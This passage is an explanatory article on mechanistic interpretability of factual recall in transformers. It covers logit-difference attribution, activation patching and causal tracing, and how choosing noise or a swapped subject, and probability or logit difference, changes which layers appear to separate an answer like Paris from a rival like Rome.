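# Which transformer layers distinguish closely related factual answers, such as capital cities

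## What it means for a layer to tell Paris from Rome

Large language models are neural networks that write text by predicting one small piece at a time. They also learn many facts during training, and even small models complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Since the early 2020s, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside neural networks, have used prompts like this to study how a model recalls a fact. These prompts are useful because the right output is short, easy to check, and changes predictably when one word of the prompt is changed.

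In "The capital of France is Paris", France is the subject, "capital of" is the relation and Paris is the answer. The model has to produce a city rather than a language or a currency, and the city has to be Paris rather than Rome. Different parts of the network might handle these two requirements, at different depths. Much of the research is about where the right answer comes from. A narrower question is which layers separate it from a rival answer, meaning a wrong answer closely related to the right one. This question can be stated exactly because of the architecture of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

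### From the prompt to a score for each word

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of this research uses GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Its tokenizer splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one for each word. A lookup table then converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model.

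From there on, every position in the prompt has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer (also known as an MLP), and each of them adds its output to the stream:

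new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

No layer overwrites the stream. A layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, twelve in GPT-2 Small. A head at the position "is" computes a weight for each position up to and including its own, and the weights sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, passes the result through a fixed matrix and adds it to the stream at "is". Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so any information about "France" in the vector at "is" must have come through one.

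A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get several thousand neuron activations, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original size. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, compare this to a key-value memory. The first matrix detects patterns, and each detected pattern determines how strongly a stored vector contributes to the output. This comparison makes feed-forward layers an obvious place to look for facts.

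After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone. The output map holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. The dot product of a token's output vector with the final residual stream is that token's logit, or score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When a name spans several tokens, experiments usually score only the first. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, count "Wash" as the answer for "Washington". These experiments can therefore compare two answers only if their first tokens differ.

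### What the network can use at "France"

The attention mask sets the weight from each position to every later position to zero, so the vector at a token cannot depend on the text after it. Word order therefore limits what the network can compute at the subject. In "The capital of France is", an attention head at "France" can bring in information from "capital of", so the network could in principle look up Paris at that position. In "France has the capital city", the vector at "France" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the capital, the currency or the president. That vector may encode Paris among many other facts about France, but the network can only select Paris at a later position.

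For a name of several tokens, such as "South Korea", the last subject token is the first position that can attend to the whole name. Most interventions on the subject take place there.

In at least one well-studied case, models use earlier text when they process the subject. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B). They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the year determines whether the answer is Real Madrid or Juventus. Stopping the subject tokens from attending to the year in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right club. The researchers then took the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year and put it into a run with a second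 year. This raised the logit of the first year's club, lowered that of the second year's club, and hardly changed the average for clubs from the remaining years. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the vector at "Ronaldo" had become specific to Ronaldo in that year.

The experiment shows that the subject position does not hold the same facts in every sentence. But it used a year rather than a relation, so it leaves open how much the vector at "France" favours Paris when "capital of" comes before it. Word order also affects measurements at the last position. Geva and colleagues found, in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, that information from the relation reaches the last position before information from the subject, even when the order of the two in the prompt changes. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts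 in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same sequence, but with a much less distinct gap when the relation comes first, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is".

### The logit difference as a sum

Because every component only adds to the residual stream, the final vector at the last position is a plain sum: the starting vector for "is", plus the output of every attention head at that position, plus the output of every feed-forward layer there. Write u(Paris) and u(Rome) for the two tokens' vectors in the output map. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the logit of Paris is the dot product of the final vector with u(Paris), and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of university course notes, describe this as moving the output map inside the sum. Subtracting the same expression for Rome gives

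logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = sum over all components c of c · (u(Paris) − u(Rome))

This is the logit difference, with one term per component. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), 12 feed-forward layers and a starting vector, so there are 157 terms, ignoring constant biases. A positive term means the component raises the logit for Paris relative to the logit for Rome. A component that raises both logits by the same amount has a term of zero, however large the amount.

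The difference also determines how strongly the model favors Paris over Rome, because under the softmax function the probability of Paris divided by the probability of Rome equals e raised to the logit difference. A single logit does not determine this ratio, since adding 10 to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that such a constant cancels in the difference.

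This example uses three invented components and toy numbers. Head A raises the scores of capitals and, somewhat less, those of other cities. Head B raises the score of anything connected with France. Feed-forward layer C raises the score of Paris a little and lowers the scores of competing cities. The starting vector contributes nothing.

| Toy component | Paris | Rome | Lyon | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
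| Head A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Head B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Feed-forward layer C | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Logit | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The logit for Paris is 5 points higher than the logit for Rome, which makes Paris about 148 times as probable. Head A contributes the most to Paris's logit, 4 of its 8 points, but it also adds 4 points to Rome's logit and so contributes nothing to the difference. Head B contributes 3 points of the difference and layer C contributes 2, 1 of them by lowering Rome's logit.

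The normalisation step complicates this. Before the output map, a transformer rescales the final vector, typically by dividing it by its standard deviation or a similar measure of its size. If one computes that divisor once and holds it fixed, the terms still add up to the true logits, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) sets out. But the divisor depends on every component. If removing Head A from the toy model shrank the divisor by a tenth, the difference between Paris and Rome would rise from 5 to about 5.6, even though Head A's own term in that difference is zero.

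The error can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared each attention head's term in GPT-2 Small with the change in the logit when they subtracted that head's output from the final vector and normalised again. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a version of GPT-2 Small retrained to work without normalisation, they did not differ. The researchers measured the logit of the correct next token in ordinary text, not the difference between two tokens' logits, so the 49% does not apply directly to Paris and Rome, but it is still a reason to distrust a ranking of components whose terms are close together.

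### The rival decides what the comparison finds

In the toy table, Paris leads Rome, Lyon and "French" by 5 points each, but A, B and C contribute different amounts to each lead. Their respective contributions are 0, 3 and 2 against Rome; 2, 0 and 3 against Lyon; and 4, 0 and 1 against "French". Someone who compared Paris only with "French" would conclude that Head A contributes most of the margin and Head B is irrelevant, while someone who used only Rome would conclude that Head B contributes most and Head A is irrelevant.

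When a model is asked for the capital of France, Rome is the right kind of answer but belongs to the wrong country. Comparing Paris with Rome therefore cancels whatever the network does to favour capitals in general and leaves the part that depends on France. For example, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads in Pythia models that raise the scores of many capitals whatever the country. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make the same argument about people's names. A head that raises the scores of all names equally does not change the difference between two names' scores, but it can change the probability of the correct name.

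"French" and "euro" belong to the right country but are the wrong kind of answer. Comparing their scores with the score for Paris cancels much of what is common to France, so the difference mostly reflects the relation. Lyon is a harder test because it is also a French city, and a network that merely combined "city" with "France" would score it as high as Paris. To separate the two, the network needs information about which city is the capital or how famous Paris is.

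Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same dependence with a different method in OLMo-3-7B. They took the vector for a person's name, subtracted the vectors of other people as a reference, and read out what the result makes the model likely to say. With the same vector for a French person, a Spanish reference brought out the word "French" in the readout, while a French reference suppressed it.

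Many experiments compare two prompts as well as two tokens, so they need a second prompt whose correct answer is the rival token. For Rome, that prompt is "The capital of Italy is", which changes the subject and keeps the relation. For "French", it is "The language of France is", which keeps the subject and changes the relation. "The currency of France is" would work for the euro, except that a model may well continue it with "the", so the wording needs adjusting until both answers come directly after the prompt. Lyon has no obvious matching prompt. Asking for a country's largest city instead of its capital doesn't help for France, because both answers are Paris. It works only for countries like Australia, where Canberra is the capital and Sydney the largest city.

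The two easier swaps start to work at different layers in real models. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the last-position vector from one prompt's run into another's, at every second layer of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. The receiving prompt was for the capital of France. A vector from the prompt for the language of France counted as successful if the output became "French", and a vector from the prompt for the capital of Japan if it became "Tokyo". In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, changing the relation began to work reliably at layer 10 and changing the country at layer 20. The relation change worked earlier in all four models, by 10 to 16 layers.

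The size of the gap depends on the success threshold. Agarwal counted a swap as taking hold once it succeeded in more than 40% of cases at two consecutive tested layers. Raising the threshold to 50% shrinks the gap in Llama-3.2-3B from 12 layers to 4. The figures for changing the subject also average over eight kinds of prompt, including plurals and past tenses, so they do not describe capitals alone.

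Agarwal then exchanged the vectors at the country's position. This worked in 90 to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, while exchanges at the last position worked in about 2%. In the late layers the pattern reversed. A vector can identify the country long before it favours that country's capital, so the early successes don't show that early layers distinguish Paris from Rome. Before the first layer, for example, the vector at "France" is just the token's entry in the lookup table. Replacing it with the vector for "Japan" amounts to editing the prompt, and the later layers then look up Tokyo as usual.

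### The tools and their limits

Agarwal's exchange is an example of activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda describe as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the experimenter saves its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered prompt. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one vector replaced by its saved counterpart, and the experimenter checks how far this restores the original answer. The alteration can be a different subject or random noise on the subject's tokens, and the choice affects the results. When the alteration is noise, the method is called causal tracing.

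Patching can show that a vector at a given layer and position carries information the answer depends on, but it can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This identifies components that process the two people but misses any that only establish that the answer is a country. Similarly, swapping France for Italy misses components that only establish that the answer is a capital.

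Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to score the result by logit difference rather than probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead. Suppose Paris leads Rome by 5 in the clean run and trails it by 5 in the corrupted run. A patch that wrecked the computation and left both logits equal would bring the difference to zero, and so appear to restore half of the answer. Checking the two logits separately exposes this problem.

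Path patching is a narrower form of activation patching. It lets a change reach only one chosen component and holds the others as they were, whereas an ordinary patch affects every later component that draws on the changed vector. Researchers can use it to test whether head B raises the model's score for Paris directly or by supplying layer C with the information that the country is France. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of components, so researchers usually begin with coarser patches.

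Knockout removes part of the model's computation without substituting an alternative. Geva and colleagues use two kinds. In attention knockout, they test where information has to travel by setting the attention weights between two positions to zero over a window of neighbouring layers, for instance from "is" back to "France". In the other kind, they replace the outputs of several consecutive attention or feed-forward layers at one position with zeros. A knockout shows what the model loses, but a vector of zeros may be unlike anything in normal operation, so some of the loss can come from general disruption and have little to do with the missing fact.

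The logit lens requires no intervention. As *Summing Up the Facts* describes it, the method stops the computation at an intermediate layer and applies the final output map to the residual stream. Comparing the scores of Paris and Rome across layers shows where Paris pulls ahead. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that this gives the level of a prediction at each layer, not how much each layer adds to it. The lens may also miss information about Paris that is present earlier in a form the output map cannot translate, and a word that shows up at an intermediate layer does not necessarily influence the final answer.

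Direct logit attribution, the calculation in the toy table, measures what one component's output adds to a logit, or to a logit difference, through the output map alone. For an attention head, the contribution can also be divided by source position, showing how much came from "France" and how much from "capital". The method takes little compute and covers every component at once. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists what it leaves out. Besides the rescaling by normalisation, later heads can amplify or cancel what a component wrote, and later feed-forward layers can transform it. That last omission is serious for the question of Paris and Rome. If a head copies "this is about France" to the last position and a feed-forward layer turns that into Paris, direct attribution attributes the answer to the feed-forward layer and little or none of it to the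 head, even though knocking out the head would destroy the answer.

### Sufficient to restore the answer, or necessary for it

Patching can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda stress are not symmetric. Copying a vector from the France run into the Italy run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer "Paris". Copying a vector from the Italy run into the France run tests whether the original vector was necessary to keep that answer, which knockouts also test.

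Tests of sufficiency and necessity give different results when components depend on one another. Suppose layer C produces Paris only if one head has delivered "France" and another has delivered "capital", and the corrupted prompt is "The currency of Italy is". Restoring either head alone does not produce Paris, because the other still delivers "Italy" or "currency", so a test of sufficiency would miss both heads. Disrupting either head in the clean run loses the answer, so a test of necessity would find both. If instead two heads both deliver "France" and one is enough, restoring either works and disrupting either does no harm, so the test of necessity misses them.

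Sufficiency is also weak evidence of where a computation took place. A vector from a late layer of the clean run contains the results of all the earlier layers. Restoring the whole residual stream at the last position, just before the output map, always recovers the answer Paris, even if the last ten layers contributed nothing to that answer.

A test of necessity can understate a head's contribution because backup heads, which do little in normal operation, become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed. At that rate, disabling the toy model's Head B, which adds 3 points to Paris's lead over Rome, would lower the lead by only about 0.9 points.

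## Restoring a corrupted prompt: the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to locate factual recall in a transformer. The researchers used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a prompt, such as the Space Needle, and then tests which internal vectors are sufficient to restore the right answer. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall the fact while the model processes the last token of the subject. Much of the later research on factual recall starts from that conclusion. But the experiment compares an intact subject with a scrambled one, so it does not test how the model distinguishes Seattle from another city.

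### Scrambling the Space Needle

The example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the prompt has seven tokens and the last subject token is "le".

In the clean run, the researchers save the vector at every token after every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's token vectors before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of GPT-2 XL's token vectors. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so a city name still fits the end of the prompt, but the probability of "Seattle" falls.

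The third run starts with the same noise. At one token and one layer, the researchers put the saved clean vector back, and the remaining layers then compute as usual. They repeat this for each combination of token and layer, which makes 336 restorations for this prompt. Two differences in probability summarise the outcome:

total effect = P(Seattle, noised) subtracted from P(Seattle, clean)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noised) subtracted from P(Seattle, noised but with one vector restored)

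If a vector's indirect effect is close to the total effect, restoring that vector alone is nearly enough to undo the damage.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements they built for the paper. They used only facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and ran each prompt with ten different draws of noise. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs. The paper reports an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

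Restoring whole vectors had large effects at the last position in the late layers and at the last subject token in the middle layers. The researchers expected the late-layer effect, since the model's prediction is computed from the vector at the last position. Restoring the last subject token's vector at layer 15 (counting from 0) raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

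The researchers then tried to separate the effects of feed-forward and attention layers by restoring only their outputs. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

| What the researchers restored | Position | Centre of the peak | Average gain in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector after one layer | Last subject token | Layer 15 | 8.7 |
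| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last subject token | Layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | Not given | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last position | Layer 32 | 8.0 |

At the last subject token, the feed-forward layers had about four times the effect of the attention layers. The attention layers at the last position had a larger effect still. (The paper reports that last result as a rise to 16.5%, from which the 8.0 points follow. Its appendix also gives a lower value for the whole vector at layer 15, a rise to 15.0%, or about 6.5 points.)

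Traces of GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar, but attention in the first layers at the last subject token was more important in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Researchers still use noise to corrupt prompts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early feed-forward site and late attention site in all four models it traces.

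### Freezing the feed-forward layers

Restoring the clean vector at "le" in layer 5 changes what every later layer computes at that token, so its effect on the output may depend mostly on those later layers. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring the vector while holding the feed-forward outputs at the same token to their values from the corrupted run. Vectors restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

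So an early clean vector helps only if later feed-forward layers can process it. Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle feed-forward layer receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds stored properties of that subject to the stream, and that attention in the high layers then copies the accumulated result to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any given fact, and they tested this by rewriting the weights of one layer. The traced layers may not be the best ones to edit.

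The freezing test shows that the answer depends on the feed-forward layers at "le". These layers might look up Seattle, or they might combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of one landmark, whose city the model looks up later. In both cases, freezing the layers would remove the effect of the early vectors, but only in the first case would the layers favour Seattle over a close rival such as Portland.

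### Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum

Zhang and Nanda repeated the feed-forward part of the experiment in GPT-2 XL, but corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject with a related one, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted prompt is now an ordinary sentence with its own right answer, Rome. Restoring a vector from the Eiffel Tower run tests whether that vector can change the answer from Rome to Paris. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, uses the same pair as its teaching example.

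Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and each serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL assigns the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, and the right answer's logit is on average 6.85 higher than that of the other prompt's answer.

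Some of the pairs are less closely related than the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. One matches the Eiffel Tower with the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto, and another matches a Nintendo accessory with a Google laptop. A third matches the Schreckhorn, a mountain in Switzerland, with Afghanistan, in prompts about which continent each is in.

The researchers restored feed-forward outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. They found the familiar peak near layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but it no longer stood out when they swapped in a different subject, whether they measured probability or logit difference. They also tried windows of three and ten layers. Across window sizes, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped subjects.

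Zhang and Nanda say they do not consider the noise results illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. They traced arithmetic in GPT-J by restoring single feed-forward layers at the last position. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, while for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results. They still recommend swaps wherever a suitable partner exists, and noise only when it does not.

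The last subject token may still be important despite the weak peak under swaps. In Agarwal's experiments on other models, exchanging the whole vector at the country's position changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases. Zhang and Nanda restored only the outputs of a few feed-forward layers, so the rest of the stream at that position, including the original token vector and whatever attention had added, still came from the Colosseum prompt. They found that a short run of feed-forward outputs restores much less of the answer when the rest of the stream represents another real subject.

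### Noise as an abnormal input

One possible reason for the disagreement is that noised token vectors are unlike anything GPT-2 XL processed in training, so the layers that receive them may behave in ways they never do with real text. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

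In this task, certain late attention heads attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, they gave Mary an average of 58% of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" made John the right answer, and the heads then attended to John the way they had attended to Mary. Adding noise to the second "John" instead divided their attention, with 26% on Mary and 21% on John. The noise hid which name the sentence repeats, but it also produced a pattern of attention that neither ordinary sentence does.

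Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that normally direct this attention. This recovered the whole logit difference between the names under the swap and about half of it under noise.

The researchers present this as tentative evidence, and it comes from a smaller model and a different task. It is also hard to reconcile with the factual recall results, because the abnormal input made restoration less effective here, while in factual recall the effects were larger under noise. Abnormal inputs may distort a trace, but this experiment does not explain why they would make the feed-forward peak higher.

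How much information about the subject survives also depends on the strength of the noise, which the experimenter chooses. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise's standard deviation to that of the token vectors, a third of their usual setting, the total effect became too small to trace reliably. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still complete the prompt correctly when the noise is even slightly weaker than the usual setting.

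### Losing the category along with the identity

Noise also removes more information than a swap does, because a swap preserves whatever the two subjects have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the example of Angela Merkel and Joe Biden.

Adding noise to the subject's tokens removes the identity of the Eiffel Tower and the information that it is a tourist attraction and a European building. Restoring any of this information may raise the probability of the right answer.

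An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the Eiffel Tower prompt has only three possible continuations, "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and noise leaves their logits at 0, 0 and 3. The probability of "Paris" is then about 5%. If the experimenter restores a vector that carries only the information "European landmark", and this adds 4 to the logits of both cities, the probability of "Paris" rises to 42%, even though the vector does not help distinguish Paris from Rome. If the experimenter had instead corrupted the prompt by replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, restoring the same vector would have no effect, because the corrupted prompt would already be about a European landmark.

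This plausibly explains part of the gap between noise and swaps, but Zhang and Nanda did not test it separately. It fits the probability results better than the logit difference results, because an equal rise in the logits for Paris and Rome cancels in the difference, yet the gap remained under that measure. General information still helps with some of their pairs, such as Paris and Kyoto, where "European" is enough to favour Paris.

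### Probability against logit difference

The choice of measure also affects which part of the subject seems most important. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs at every token, again five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
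|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Restoring the last subject token has a much larger effect than restoring other tokens when the effect is measured by probability. Its lead is small when the effect is measured by logit difference and the prompt is corrupted with swaps. With noise, the middle tokens have a larger total effect on logit difference. The last subject token also appeared more important in GPT-J when the effect was measured by probability. Part of the evidence that this token is decisive therefore depends on using probability as the measure.

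Probability can exaggerate differences between sites because the same change in logits can shift it by different amounts. Suppose Paris and Rome are the only options and the logit for Paris is 6.85 below the logit for Rome in the swapped run. Restoring a site that adds 5 to the logit difference raises the probability of Paris from 0.1% to about 14%, while restoring one that adds 8 raises it to about 76%. The second site's effect is 1.6 times the first's when measured by logit difference, but more than five times when measured by probability.

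Measuring probability can also hide components that lower the right answer's score. If Paris has a probability of 3% in the corrupted run, no restoration can lower it by more than 3 percentage points. In the experiment with names, this limit hid one of two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of the right name. A component that raises the score of Rome relative to Paris could be missed in the same way.

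Measuring logit difference is not enough to make noise tracing a test of close rivals. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer from CounterFact. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is Virginia and the wrong one is Milan. A vector that encoded only "in the United States" could account for much of that difference, but it would not help distinguish Virginia from Maryland.

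Normalised logit difference measures the share of the lost logit difference that a restoration recovers. If components contributed independently, noise and swaps would give the same result on this measure. Suppose a layer adds 1 point to Paris's lead over Rome in the Eiffel Tower run and subtracts 1 point in the Colosseum run, while noise reduces its contribution to zero. Restoring the layer then gains 2 points after a swap and 1 point after noise. If the other layers behave in the same way, the swap also removes twice as many points in total, so the recovered share is identical. A gap of two to five times between the methods suggests that either noise does not reduce contributions to zero or the effect of a restored output depends on what the other layers receive.

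### Restoring several layers at once

Zhang and Nanda found more direct evidence that layers depend on one another when they compared restoring several neighbouring layers together with restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across the combinations of corruption, measure and window size they tried, joint restoration typically raised the peak by at least 20%. Restoring single feed-forward layers produced no strong peak in the middle of the network under any combination of corruption and measure.

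The researchers offer two possible explanations for the higher peak. When the experimenter restores one layer, its neighbours still process corrupted vectors and add corrupted outputs. Restoring a whole window removes that interference, so part of the gain may come from suppressing the damage and have little to do with recall. Alternatively, several layers may produce the right answer together although none can do so alone. The higher peak would then reflect a real joint computation, which the sum of the layers' separate effects understates.

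Testing single layers is inconclusive. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether that component's effect would stay the same after a change to an earlier component.

Wide windows also make the location less precise. In the traces of Meng and colleagues, the feed-forward peak at layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the layers in GPT-2 XL. The wide window helps explain why the original peak looked so pronounced, but it does not alone explain why noise and swaps give different results, because Zhang and Nanda found higher peaks under noise at each window size.

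### A trained replacement for the subject

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing an internal vector. The replacement deletes the information in the original, but it can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing and try to avoid. Spoofing may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or put the model into a state that never occurred in training. Swapping in the Colosseum risks the first kind of spoofing, and noise risks the second.

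Li and Janson instead replace the subject's token vectors with a constant that is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about which subject the prompt originally named. They train this constant so that the run with a restored component gives the right answer a probability as close as possible to the clean run's. The aim is to interfere as little as possible with the rest of the computation.

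They tested this on GPT-2 XL with the prompts of Meng and colleagues and similar ones from later work. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and measured effects on the other 40%. The right answer averaged a probability of 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the constant removed more of the information the answer depends on. It also gave sharper traces.

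The clearest example is attention at the last position. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone.

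At the subject's tokens, restoring nine attention layers at a time under noise had small positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30. With the constant, Li and Janson found large effects for layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. These results support the view that noise can spread weak effects over layers that contribute little. They also strengthen the evidence for the role of late attention at the last position, which Meng and colleagues emphasized less than the feed-forward layers in their conclusions.

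However, Li and Janson still measured the probability of the right answer without comparing it with a rival. They also used a single constant for people, companies and landmarks, which removes the subject's category as well as its identity. The method reduces the problem of abnormal inputs, but a restored component can still raise the probability of Paris just by indicating that the subject is a European landmark.

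### Averages over very different traces

These figures are averages, and individual facts can differ from them. Meng and colleagues show several exceptions in their appendix. When GPT-2 XL locates the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and restoring vectors at "Electric" has little effect. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows". In a prompt about a musician, no feed-forward window within the name is decisive, and GPT-2 XL seems to predict the piano from the word "performing".

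Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the tracing with the original settings and called the division between early feed-forward layers and late attention layers "not stable". They report that many individual facts do not show it, but do not say how many. One of their examples, taken from the original paper, has strong feed-forward effects at both the early and late sites. Their new average does show the division, along with a weaker feed-forward effect at the late site.

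Niu and colleagues also traced subject-verb agreement. The feed-forward layers had their strongest effect at layers 30 to 35, later than attention, which peaked at around layer 25. The order that Meng and colleagues found is therefore not a general feature of how the model processes a prompt. This does not refute their account of how the model recalls facts, since recalling a city and choosing between "is" and "are" may well use different layers.

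Some of the variation between facts may arise because a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model can complete this with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name looks Swedish. The researchers examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which were the basis for the original conclusion. They judged that the model probably uses shortcuts of this kind for 510 of them, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for it to have memorised the fact.

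They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and used noise to trace 1,000 prompts from each. For exact recall, they chose facts about well-known subjects that the model completed consistently across paraphrases, and they filtered out prompts with obvious cues. For shortcuts, they used invented subjects, so the model could not have memorised facts about them. The third set contained prompts for which the model's guesses changed with the wording.

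Only exact recall produced a clear feed-forward peak in the middle layers at the last subject token. With shortcuts, no position was decisive. With guesses, late layers at the last position had the largest effect. Yet when the researchers mixed the three sets in roughly equal parts, the average showed the familiar peak in the middle layers, even though about two thirds of the sample came from sets without a clear one.

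This result partly supports the original hypothesis, because the peak appears where the model is most likely to be using a stored fact. It also shows that an average is limited evidence about any particular prompt. Saynova and colleagues used page views to estimate which facts the model had memorised, and they acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts. Their results also changed with the probability of the predictions they selected, so the boundaries between the sets are not exact.

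### What each corruption can separate

Corrupting the prompt with noise gives the least specific evidence about how a model chooses between close rivals. A site that restores "Seattle" carries useful information about the Space Needle, but that information may be no more specific than "American landmark". This would make Seattle more likely than Milan but not more likely than Portland. Li and Janson's constant locates the useful information more precisely but leaves its content just as uncertain.

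Swapping the subject is a more specific test, but how specific depends on the two subjects. With the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, a component can restore the answer only if it carries information that differs between them. That information cannot be just "European landmark", but it could be just "in France". To rule that out as well, the second subject would have to be a landmark in another French city, such as Lyon. The 145 pairs include both closely and distantly related subjects, so their average does not show how the layers distinguish the most closely related answers.

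For GPT-2 XL, the swaps therefore weaken the case that a narrow band of middle feed-forward layers makes this choice. They don't identify another place where it happens, since Zhang and Nanda restored only feed-forward outputs in their factual prompts. In the original traces, the late attention layers at the last position had the largest effect of any group of layers. But those traces used noise instead of swaps, so they don't show whether these layers distinguish Paris from Rome or mainly deliver information that both answers share.

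## Blocking attention to see how the answer reaches the last position

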